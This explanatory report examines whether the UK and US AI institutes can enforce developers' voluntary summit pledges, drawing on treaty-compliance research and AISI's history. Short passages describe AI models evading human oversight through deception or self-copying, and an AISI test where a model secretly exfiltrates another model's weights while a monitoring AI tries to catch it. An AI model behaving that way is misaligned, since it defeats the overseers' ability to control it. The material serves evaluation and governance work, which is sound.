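# Can national AI safety institutes hold developers to their summit pledges?

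## What did AI developers promise at the summits, and what are the national institutes?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States launched the first two in November 2023, around the time of the first international AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England. Three more summits followed, in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). At these summits, governments and AI developers made summit pledges, which are public, non-binding promises about how they will develop, test and release the most capable models. No international body enforces these pledges, and developers choose whether to let the national institutes test unreleased models. Whether the institutes can help enforce the pledges under that arrangement depends first on what was promised and who promised it.

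### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes them as models that can do many kinds of task and that equal or surpass the most advanced models of the day, so the term covers different models as the technology improves.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Testers might check whether a model gives real help towards making a chemical weapon, and whether a determined user can get past the refusals its developer trained into it.

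A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks and what it does when they grow. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of these documents by the research non-profit METR, includes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The main tool in a framework is the threshold, the level of risk or capability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or halt. For example, a developer might set a threshold at the point where a model could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. It might then run evaluations to see how close a new model comes, and delay the release until better safeguards reduce the risk.

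Pre-deployment access is permission for an outside body to test a model before its public release. A body that does this testing is an evaluator. A monitor compares a developer's conduct with its promise and reports the result, while a regulator can compel the developer to act and penalise it if it does not.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Two documents from the Bletchley Park summit concern testing, and each is backed by different parties. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. They warned of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They wrote that developers of unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and encouraged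 developers to be open about how they measure and limit harmful capabilities. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop risk-based policies at home and support an international research network. No company was a party to the declaration, so it contains no promises by developers.

The developers' part came on the second day, in a smaller session on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of what that session agreed, lists ten countries and the EU, but not China, alongside Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The participants recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models against national security, safety and societal risks. Developers remained responsible for testing their own models and fixing the problems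 they found. Governments took on a growing role in seeing that outsiders also evaluate the models, before and after deployment, and planned to share the results with other countries where it was safe to do so.

Although the statement does not use the word "access", a company that backed government testing before deployment also backed pre-deployment access, at least by implication, because nobody outside the company can test an unreleased model without its permission. Access was in this sense part of the promise, as well as a means of checking other promises. A developer that keeps an unreleased model from every government evaluator falls short of what it supported at Bletchley Park, whatever the tests would have found.

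How far short developers fell is debatable because the wording is loose. The document is a chair's summary of a meeting, not a signed contract. It lists no models, sets no minimum testing period and includes no procedure for when a developer refuses. The governments also tied their role to models developed in their own countries, so an American developer could claim that it owed cooperation to the US government and not to the British one. But the same text preserves governments' responsibility to protect their citizens wherever a model is deployed, which counts against that reading.

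A UK government press release described the agreement as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for deciding whether their models were safe. That is a fair description of the direction, but the participants did not give any government a say in whether a model was released.

### Seoul, May 2024

Developers made their most detailed promises on 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, when the UK and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* names 16 signatories. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists the home countries of the other seven: Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea),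 G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu.ai (China). MLex (2025) reported that four more companies joined in February 2025: Nvidia and Magic from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.ai from China. That brought the total to 20, including 11 American and three Chinese companies.

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, groups eight numbered commitments under three outcomes, paraphrased below.

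Outcome 1: companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models.

- I. They assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They consider what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it and how well the safeguards work. They also take account of outside evaluations as appropriate, for instance by independent testers or their home governments.
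- II. They set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and they track whether a model has crossed one or is getting close. They explain how they chose the thresholds and give examples. Trusted actors, including home governments as appropriate, contribute to the definitions.
- III. They explain how they will choose and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds, such as changing a model's behaviour or protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.
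- IV. They set out in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. They continue only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below it. In the extreme case, where no safeguard is enough, they do not develop or deploy the model at all.
- V. They keep investing in their ability to do all of this, and they contribute to best practice and international standards.

Outcome 2: companies are accountable for developing and deploying their models safely.

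- VI. They keep to commitments I to V, with internal governance that they review continuously and with clear roles and enough resources.

Outcome 3: companies are suitably transparent to outsiders, including governments.

- VII. They tell the public how they are carrying out commitments I to VI, unless publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They still share the more detailed information with trusted actors, including their home governments or an appointed body, as appropriate.
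- VIII. They explain how, if at all, governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their framework and whether they are following it.

The signatories also affirmed current best practices, including internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail or do harm), protection against insider threats, and public reports on what models can and cannot do.

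Commitment IV is the strongest of the eight, since it can require a company to abandon a product. Its force depends on the company, which chooses the threshold, measures the model against it and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The company may also revise its approach later if it publishes the change and the reasons. A closing note to the commitments adds one condition that would help an outsider, which is that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

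Commitment I lists government testing as only one of several sources a company should consider, and none of the eight Seoul commitments obliges a company to hand an unreleased model to a government. The promise of pre-deployment access therefore rests mainly on the Bletchley testing statement, which fewer companies backed. Nine of the 20 Seoul signatories took part in it (counting Google and Google DeepMind as one). The other 11 include all three Chinese companies and both organisations from the Emirates.

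"Home government" means only the government of the country where a company has its headquarters. Eleven signatories have their headquarters in the United States and none in the United Kingdom, which limits what a British institute can expect under the commitments alone.

Several people who welcomed the commitments expected law to follow. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, said in the UK release that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany a voluntary commitment. Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, saw the commitments as groundwork for domestic regulation.

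Governments made separate promises at Seoul, in three texts. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), leaders of ten countries and the EU supported efforts to create or expand safety institutes. They did no more than "note" the company commitments. An annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), sets out a shared ambition for an international network to advance AI safety science, which could involve sharing tests and information about models.

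The following day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds for severe risk, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Their two examples of severe risk were a model that meaningfully helps non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight, for instance by deception or by copying itself without permission. China attended but is not among the signatories listed in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

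The ministers at Seoul used softer language about testing than the smaller group at Bletchley Park had six months earlier. The Bletchley participants spoke of governments "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", whereas the ministers recognised a role in "promoting credible external evaluations", and only for models that could pose severe risks.

### Paris, February 2025, and New Delhi, February 2026

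The Paris summit added little on either subject. Governments and organisations endorsed the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which concerns wider access to AI, its effect on jobs and its use of energy. Its concrete measures include a platform for public-interest AI projects and an observatory, with the International Energy Agency, on AI's energy impact. The signatories noted the voluntary commitments of the earlier summits but did not extend them. The statement contains none of the risk thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then, and no new promise from developers about testing. The summit was also the deadline for developers' safety frameworks. Many of the developers that had promised one met the deadline, according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis from a Washington think tank,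 but none presented its framework at the event.

CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs that signed the Paris statement, including China. The United Kingdom and the United States, whose institutes had led the way in government testing, declined to sign. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. The Law Gazette noted that the American government did not explain its refusal, but CSIS relayed reports that American officials disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and he put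 growth ahead of safety.

At New Delhi a year later, governments and developers again made separate promises. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations had adopted a non-binding declaration on inclusive, human-centred AI, this time with both American and Chinese support. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) reported more than 90.

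Under the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which are also voluntary, developers were asked to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, so that policymakers can study the effects on jobs and productivity. They were also asked to strengthen testing in under-represented languages and cultural settings, especially in the Global South. *The Big Picture*, an account by the consultancy The Asia Group, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the participants, along with the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket.

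As Nolan describes them, neither commitment concerns severe risk or government testing before release. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, complained to Nolan that child safety, national security and loss of control had come up in the corridors but were missing from the official outcome. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, thought it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all and hoped binding agreements would follow. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) traces the same shift across the summits, from the existential risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park to AI's practical impact at New Delhi. The later summits did not cancel the earlier promises, but anyone who wants to hold a developer to a pledge on severe risk must rely on the 2023 and 2024 texts.

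### The institutes

The two institutes with the closest links to the leading developers are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The UK government launched AISI at the Bletchley Park summit to build public capability for safety testing and research AI safety. Its first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, including those due for release in 2024. TelecomTV's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* gives its initial funding as £100 million. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute the same week, on 1 November 2023, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*. Both began as "AI Safety Institutes" and took their present names in 2025. Japan and Singapore had their own institutes by the time of the Seoul summit. AISI and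 CAISI test models with the developer's agreement, in some cases before release, but they are not regulators and cannot fine a company that refuses.

### Who was to check the promises?

The parties at Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris did not give any body the task of checking whether developers kept their promises. Commitments VII and VIII come closest. Under commitment VII, a company shares detailed information with its home government or an "appointed body", but the signatories did not say who would appoint that body or what it should do if the information showed a broken promise. Under commitment VIII, a company explains how, "if at all", outsiders help assess its adherence to its own framework, so it may answer that they do not.

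The Seoul commitments do not name the safety institutes. A UK government press release went further, stating that developers would take input from AI safety institutes when setting their thresholds. The governments' own Seoul texts assign the institutes scientific work, such as sharing evaluation datasets and developing testing guidelines. The Statement of Intent mentions monitoring AI harms and safety incidents, but not compliance. At Paris, the signatories looked forward to following up on their commitments at several later conferences, but again chose no one to do the checking.

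Nolan's account of New Delhi also mentions no arrangement for checking the two commitments made there. It does report that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his address. Most Seoul signatories are American, and because their government opposes an international overseer, the national institutes are the nearest available candidates for the job. They can see some of the evidence a monitor would need, but they have no instruction from any of these three summits to compare it with what a developer promised or to publish the result.

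## What does a national body need in order to enforce an international pledge?

Governments keep many international agreements that no outside power enforces. The summit pledges have no international enforcer either, so political scientists' research on why governments keep such agreements suggests a test for AISI and CAISI. But the research deals mainly with governments and treaties, so parts of it do not apply to companies and voluntary promises.

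### Pledge-and-review

The summit pledges resemble a design called pledge-and-review, in which parties set their own promises, report on their progress, and face scrutiny but no sanctions if they fall short. The best-known example is the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. Each country chooses its own target for cutting emissions, reports on its progress and sets a new target every five years. No international body can punish a country that misses its target. Reluctant parties find it easier to join on these terms, and the United States pressed for the design partly to avoid new legal obligations.

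The Seoul commitments include pledges but no process for reviewing whether developers keep them. A national institute could do the review, but it would change developers' conduct only if somebody reacted to it.

### How pressure at home can take the place of sanctions

When a government keeps an international agreement, some groups in the country gain and others lose. In *Why Comply?*, Dai (2005) treats these groups as a source of enforcement. Under an acid rain treaty, for example, people who live near damaged forests and lakes gain from lower emissions, while power companies bear much of the cost.

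Dai, a political scientist, built a game-theoretic model (a mathematical account of how people act when each must allow for others' choices) of a government's decision to comply. In the model, the decision depends on these groups' electoral leverage, meaning how much they can help or hurt the government at the polls, and on how much they know about what the government has done. A group that lacks either one has little effect, so even a large group of voters matters little if it cannot tell that the government broke its promise.

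An international institution can influence a government without any power to punish it. *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons 2010) describes a theory in which a weak treaty body may still publish new information about a government's record, which voters can use against the government. A domestic compliance constituency is a group or body inside a country that has both the motive and the means to press for an international promise to be kept. *International Institutions and National Policies* (Dai 2007) extended the theory to environmental, human rights, economic and security agreements, and gave campaign groups and social movements a larger part in it.

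Her 2005 article illustrates the theory with only one case, the European agreements on acid rain. That case also shows that a high rate of compliance proves little. In 1985, 21 countries signed a protocol to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent by 1993. The parties complied fully, but critics thought the cuts were too small to matter much for the environment. A general reason for caution is that states seldom join institutions that require things they do not intend to do, as a 2013 post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva argues. The same goes for developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, so their having one now is poor evidence that the pledge changed anything.

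Domestic pressure can also work against a promise. Dai (2006), in *The Conditional Nature of Democratic Compliance*, modelled competing groups of voters and found that democratic institutions help compliance only under some conditions. The blog post relays a similar point from the political scientist Stephen Chaudoin, that those who lose from compliance matter too. In AI, the likely losers are developers and their investors. Strict adherence to a safety pledge may delay a product, and they know what the delay would cost them, while the many people who would be safer are mostly unaware of the benefit.

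### What human rights treaties add

Simmons (2009), in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, studied agreements that foreign governments have especially little reason to enforce. A country that breaks a trade agreement can expect its partners to retaliate, but no government will mistreat its own citizens because another government mistreats theirs. If human rights treaties have an effect, Simmons argued, they have it mainly through politics inside the country that ratified them. She described three routes:

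- Agendas. A government that must decide whether to ratify a treaty has to take a position on an issue it might otherwise have left alone. This matters most where the government is broadly sympathetic but had other priorities.
- Litigation. Once a treaty has force in domestic law, people can rely on it in court. Israel's Supreme Court, for example, held that certain interrogation practices broke the country's obligations under the UN Convention against Torture. The Israeli parliament remained free to override the ruling, but only by legislating openly for those practices.
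- Mobilisation. People organise when they value a right and think they have a real chance of winning it. A ratified treaty can raise both the value and the chance, because campaigners can point to a promise that their own government made.

Simmons tested the argument with statistics on outcomes such as fair trials, torture and child labour, and with case studies of Chile, Israel, Japan and Colombia. She found that ratification led to better practices on average, especially in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. Citizens of stable autocracies have little chance of winning the rights in a treaty, and citizens of stable democracies already have most of them.

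The United Kingdom and the United States are both stable democracies, where her results seem to offer little promise. She attributes this to citizens lacking a motive, but that explanation does not obviously apply to AI, where the public has few established protections to fall back on.

Simmons later tried to measure whether people hold a government to its word. *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons 2012) describes surveys that asked whether the respondents' country should limit psychological abuse of detainees even if this made it harder to gather intelligence. Half of the respondents also read that their country had ratified a treaty against such abuse. Reading this raised the share answering "yes" from 56 to 67 per cent among Americans and from 37 to 50 per cent among Colombians. The respondents were students, academics and conference attendees, so the general public might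 react less strongly.

The wider evidence is disputed. Earlier statistical studies by Linda Camp Keith and Oona Hathaway did not find that human rights treaties improved conduct. Governments also choose which treaties to ratify, so it is hard to separate a treaty's effect from the intentions that led a government to join, and Simmons accepts that the methods for separating them are highly imperfect. The legal scholar Eric Posner objected that her research covered only a handful of treaty provisions, and that countries may comply less with provisions whose results are hard to measure. His second point matters for AI because much of what developers promised at Seoul is hard to measure.

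Another obstacle to applying her work to the summit pledges is that the agenda and litigation routes depend on ratification and domestic law. No parliament ratified the Seoul commitments, and they give nobody a right to sue. The remaining route is mobilisation, in which campaigners, journalists and legislators can quote a developer's promise back to it, though a ratified treaty would give them more to work with.

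### Five conditions for a national monitor

The research suggests five conditions a national body should meet to help enforce an international pledge. The list is this report's synthesis; neither Dai nor Simmons proposes it.

1. A standard precise enough to be broken. Two informed people with the same facts should be able to agree on whether a party kept its promise. As Simmons notes, precise wording leaves less room for a party to deny a violation plausibly. A promise to publish a document by a certain date meets this condition. A promise to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" does not.

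2. Information about conduct. The monitor needs to know what the party did, from evidence that goes beyond the party's own account. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, points out that a party to an agreement knows more about its own compliance than anyone else does, and that virtually every method of securing compliance requires some of that information.

3. Independence from the party watched. The watched party should not control the monitor's appointments, budget, access to evidence or freedom to publish. Simmons makes a similar demand of courts, which are unlikely to rule against a government that controls them.

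4. An audience that will act on a report. Somebody must have a reason to care about the finding and some power over the party concerned. The audience could be voters, a legislature, a court, a regulator or a company's customers.

5. A consequence. A bad report must make something more likely that the party wants to avoid. This could be a court order, a lost election, a lost contract or an embarrassing public explanation, and a small consequence will deter only a small temptation.

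Monitors get information in different ways. Dai contrasts the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which uses inspections, with most human rights bodies, which rarely do more than collect governments' reports on themselves. World trade rules rely on complaints by member states. A complaint system costs little to run, but it works only if victims can detect the breach. An exporter soon notices an illegal tariff, but a person harmed by an AI model would probably never learn that its developer had skipped a promised test. An AI monitor therefore needs something closer to inspection, or help from a developer's own staff.

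Dai also separates collecting information from using it to change behaviour. A monitor does not have to punish anyone itself, so AISI and CAISI might still help enforce the pledges even though they are not regulators. But if they cannot impose consequences, someone else must be able to.

### A working example: the UK Climate Change Committee

The Climate Change Committee is an independent body that advises the UK's governments on emissions and reports on their progress. Parliament created it through the Climate Change Act 2008, which also set an emissions target for 2050. Ministers must set legally binding limits on emissions, known as carbon budgets, for successive five-year periods and must prepare policies to meet them.

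Section 36 of the Act requires the Committee to report to Parliament and the devolved legislatures each year, by 30 June, on progress towards the carbon budgets and the 2050 target. The report must cover what still needs to happen and whether the government is likely to succeed. Under section 37, the government must lay a response before Parliament by 15 October. The Committee also recommends the level of each budget. Ministers may choose a different level, but they must publish their reasons.

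The Committee easily meets the first two conditions, since a carbon budget is a number and the official statistics on emissions are public. It is independent, but not completely. Ministers in the UK and devolved governments appoint its members, fund it and can direct how it does its work, but they cannot direct the content of its advice or reports. Parliament, the press and campaign groups are its audience, and the consequences range from an awkward debate to a defeat in court.

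The Committee has clearly influenced policy. In May 2019 it recommended that the United Kingdom cut its net emissions to zero by 2050, instead of the existing target of an 80 per cent cut from 1990 levels. The government changed the law the following month.

Its findings on Scotland had a less welcome effect. Scotland has its own climate legislation, under which the Committee also reports, and had a target to cut emissions by 75 per cent by 2030. In March 2024 the Committee reported that the target was no longer credible, and a month later the Scottish Government responded by announcing that it would abandon the target. An AI developer could respond to a critical report in the same way, by rewriting a threshold that it expected to cross.

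Court cases show how much the system depends on the Act. In July 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's Net Zero Strategy did not meet the Act's requirements. Officials had not given the minister enough information about what individual policies would contribute. The published strategy also left out their calculation that the policies they could quantify would deliver only about 95 per cent of the cuts needed for the 2033–2037 budget. The government produced a new plan in 2023, which the court also found unlawful in May 2024. Environmental and legal campaign groups, not the Committee, brought these cases, and the rulings were based on ministers' duties under the Act. If the Committee had been reporting on a voluntary promise, the campaigners would have had no such duties to rely on.

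Ministers have also disregarded the Committee without legal penalty, because the duty to respond requires a government to explain itself but not to agree. In its June 2023 report, the Committee advised that no airport should expand until the government had a UK-wide framework for managing airport capacity. Neither the Conservative government of the time nor its Labour successor adopted that condition. In January 2025 the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, backed a third runway at Heathrow, and later that year ministers approved a second runway at Gatwick.

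Nor is the arrangement permanent. Kemi Badenoch, the leader of the Conservative Party, promised in October 2025 to repeal the Act.

### How well does the comparison hold?

The Committee watches a government that has legal duties, whereas an AI institute would watch private companies, many of them foreign, whose summit pledges are not legally binding. This weakens the last two conditions in particular. Voters cannot remove the head of an AI company as they can a government, so they would have to press their own government to act against the developer, for example through legislation or by refusing to buy its products. That adds a step to Dai's mechanism, and the step is harder when the company's headquarters and most of its staff are in another country.

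Customers and investors could pressure a developer more directly, and some companies may value their reputation for safety more than a government values its reputation on climate. This is plausible, but treaty research offers little evidence either way.

A second difference is access to information. The Committee can still see the official emissions statistics after it publishes a harsh report. An institute that tests unreleased models with the developer's permission could lose access to the next model if it published a damaging finding, which gives it a reason to be careful even if no developer ever makes that threat. The information and independence conditions can therefore conflict for an AI institute, because the most useful evidence comes from the developer it would have to criticise.

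The institutes also sit inside governments, whereas the Committee is a separate statutory body. Governments want investment from AI companies and use their products, so they may be slow to criticize those companies publicly. Governments also made their own pledges at the summits. An institute inside a ministry is badly placed to report that its own minister failed to keep one, and a parliamentary committee or a national audit office could do so more credibly.

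An AI institute may have more to offer than the Committee in one respect, because it can test a model that almost nobody outside the company has seen, while much of the Committee's work interprets figures that anyone can obtain. If domestic pressure depends on what the public and legislators know, as Dai argues, an institute that can tell them something new could have considerable influence. To use that influence, it must be free to publish its findings and able to relate them to a particular promise.

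What a national body needs may also depend on the pledge. It takes no institute to check whether a developer has published a safety framework, since anyone with an internet connection can do it. Checking whether the developer stopped work when a model reached a threshold is much harder, because an outsider would need test results and internal records that the company controls. Proposals for new legal powers over AI developers are partly an attempt to secure that access.

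## What are the two institutes charged with, and what did their 2025 renamings change?

AISI and CAISI both dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. Critics saw a retreat from the concerns that had led governments to create them, while the British government insisted that its institute's work would stay the same. Each institute's work before and after its renaming is better evidence of any change than its name. Its mandate also matters, because an institute with the skill to check a summit pledge may not have been instructed to do so.

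### AISI's mandate

Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, presented AISI's founding paper to Parliament in November 2023. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), its mission is "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It began with three functions:

- Evaluation. AISI tests advanced models to learn what they can do, how secure they are and how they might affect society.
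- Research. AISI works on the science of AI safety, including better methods of testing, and supports outside researchers.
- Information exchange. AISI shares what it learns with policymakers, other governments, companies and the public. The channels for this are voluntary.

The government expected early tests to cover four areas. AISI would test for misuse, such as help with cybercrime or weapons, and for harm to society, including bias, discrimination, manipulation and damage to democracy. It would also look for weaknesses in safeguards and for abilities that could lead to a loss of human control, such as a model deceiving its operators or copying itself.

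According to the paper, AISI is not a regulator and does not decide what the government regulates. It does not certify models as safe and is not responsible for release decisions. If AISI found a severe risk in a model a week before launch, the developer would still decide whether to release it.

Part of this restraint has a technical basis. Tests can miss some of a model's capabilities, so a good result does not prove that the model is safe, as the government acknowledged. That is a reason to withhold a safety certificate, but it was a political choice to give AISI no say when a test reveals a serious problem and to leave the decision to developers.

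The government also recognised that AISI's work would depend on access to companies' models. Leading developers had promised AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, priority access to their models, but the government said only that it would "seek" the same for the new institute. It was developing processes for companies to respond to AISI's findings and act on the risks governments identified, but the paper contains no penalty for companies that do neither.

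The government's reasons for wanting its own testers are closer to a monitor's concerns. In 2023 most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that made them, and governments could not verify the results. Companies also lacked the sensitive knowledge needed to test for some national security risks. An institute that can repeat a developer's test can check one of the claims on which the developer's safety framework depends. But the government wanted this evidence mainly to inform policy and warn of new risks, and did not ask AISI to judge whether a company had kept its pledges.

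### AISI's place in government

AISI is part of a government department. It began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and has described itself as a directorate, or internal division, of DSIT. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates policy across government. The government's official page for the institute, *AI Security Institute*, confirms the move, although parts of AISI's own website continued to name DSIT.

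The government created AISI through a policy paper, without an Act of Parliament like the one that established the Climate Change Committee. Ministers renamed AISI in a speech and moved it to another department in a reorganisation, and they could change its priorities just as easily.

The move put AISI closer to the prime minister, which may help its warnings reach the people who can act on them. It also put AISI in the department that now leads the civil service's adoption of AI. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government has the job of driving AI strategy and finding opportunities for growth. The Cabinet Office therefore has reasons to stay on good terms with the companies whose models AISI tests.

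That tension existed before the move. The 2025 press release that announced AISI's new name also announced a partnership with Anthropic, whose models AISI evaluates, on using AI in public services and for economic growth. A separate part of the department negotiated the deal, and there is no evidence that it influenced any test.

Several people close to the government criticised the reorganisation. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported a warning from AISI's chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. Matt Clifford, a former adviser on AI to the prime minister, called the break-up of DSIT "a big mistake" that would waste time. Both objected to the disruption, and neither argued that the Cabinet Office was the wrong long-term home for AISI.

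### AISI's budget, staff and leaders

AISI has far more money than most bodies of its kind. In 2023 the government promised to keep annual funding at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, provided AISI could show it still needed the money. By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute put its funding at £66 million a year. It also had priority access to publicly funded computing power and could distribute more than £15 million in research grants.

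The government announced a further £120 million on 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is about 1.8 years of the earlier budget, so its effect on annual spending depends on how many years it has to cover. Reid (2026) described AISI as the best-funded government agency focused on regularly evaluating the most advanced models in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*.

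The same Budget included £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The unit will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, go rogue. Investigating incidents is closer to a monitor's work than testing models before release is. The government chose to fund this work separately from AISI.

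Staff numbers have grown quickly. Hogarth wrote in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that DSIT employed one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and more than 100 technical staff by mid-2026.

Its leadership has been less settled. In mid-2026 the interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Jade Leung, who had helped build AISI, gave up her full-time jobs as its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of September for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would stay on as vice-chair and advise the AI Taskforce on security. By the end of November AISI had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (*Letter to Prime Minister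 Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

Many of AISI's senior staff came from the industry. Leung led a governance team at OpenAI, and the chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AISI would struggle to test the best models without people who know how developers build them. But these evaluators may have friends, former colleagues or future employers at the companies they examine. Public funding protects AISI from direct financial dependence on developers, but it does not remove these ties.

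### AISI becomes the AI Security Institute

Peter Kyle, Donelan's successor, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that AISI's scientists "are not looking into freedom of speech" and do not decide what counts as bias or discrimination. He said they were studying the most serious emerging risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and the loss of human control. He also assured companies that AISI's testing was not a barrier to market access.

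Along with the change, a new criminal misuse team would study fraud, child sexual abuse and other crimes with the Home Office, and AISI would also assess models' scientific capabilities with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. Kyle also told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not they are openly available. He added that the government could not discuss the results publicly but would share them with allies.

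That last restriction matters for enforcement because voters and campaigners cannot react to a finding that only allied governments have seen. AISI does publish some results, including a comparison of how well open and closed models perform at cyber tasks, but AISI and ministers decide case by case what to publish.

Kyle's accounts of how much had changed are hard to reconcile. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he promised that AISI's work "won't change" and in the same sentence described a "renewed focus". Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) claimed that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had.

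The founding paper contradicts Kyle's claim as a description of AISI's mandate. It included bias and discrimination in the area on harm to society, and its possible research projects included tools to find bias in training data. The claim is more accurate as a description of AISI's practice. The tests of publicly available models that AISI reported in May 2024, nine months before the renaming, covered cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems, but not bias. Hogarth also said in the press release that the focus had been on security from the start.

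In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department, DSIT, was dealing with bias through other programmes, such as a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems. DSIT has since lost its functions to other departments.

Dropping bias from its work has little effect on AISI's ability to check the Seoul commitments, which concern severe risks. It matters more for the Bletchley testing statement, which also covers societal risks, including some that AISI no longer intends to look at.

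### AISI's research since the renaming

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published under the new name, lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, science that could help make weapons, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, human influence and societal resilience. Most of them have a counterpart in the founding paper. Manipulation and persuasion, for example, moved from the societal impacts heading to "human influence". The new list adds criminal misuse as a separate area and has no separate area for bias.

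AISI has kept working on loss of control, the subject people most often associate with "safety". It built a benchmark of 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet without help. In one evaluation, a model must finish a legitimate task while secretly copying out another model's weights, and a second AI system tries to catch it. AISI would have had little reason to build such tests if the renaming had been a retreat from this kind of risk.

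The institute has also funded outside research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their designers intend. The Alignment Project, which the UK government launched after the renaming, offers grants of up to £1 million and up to £5 million in cloud computing credits.

The new criminal misuse work looks much like AISI's older work on safeguards. Researchers wrote requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement, reworded them many times and sent them to several models. Another AI system graded each answer as a refusal, an insubstantial reply or substantial help. AISI acknowledges that these tests have used only text and single questions, and that they measure a model's willingness to help with a crime. They do not show how much a real criminal would gain.

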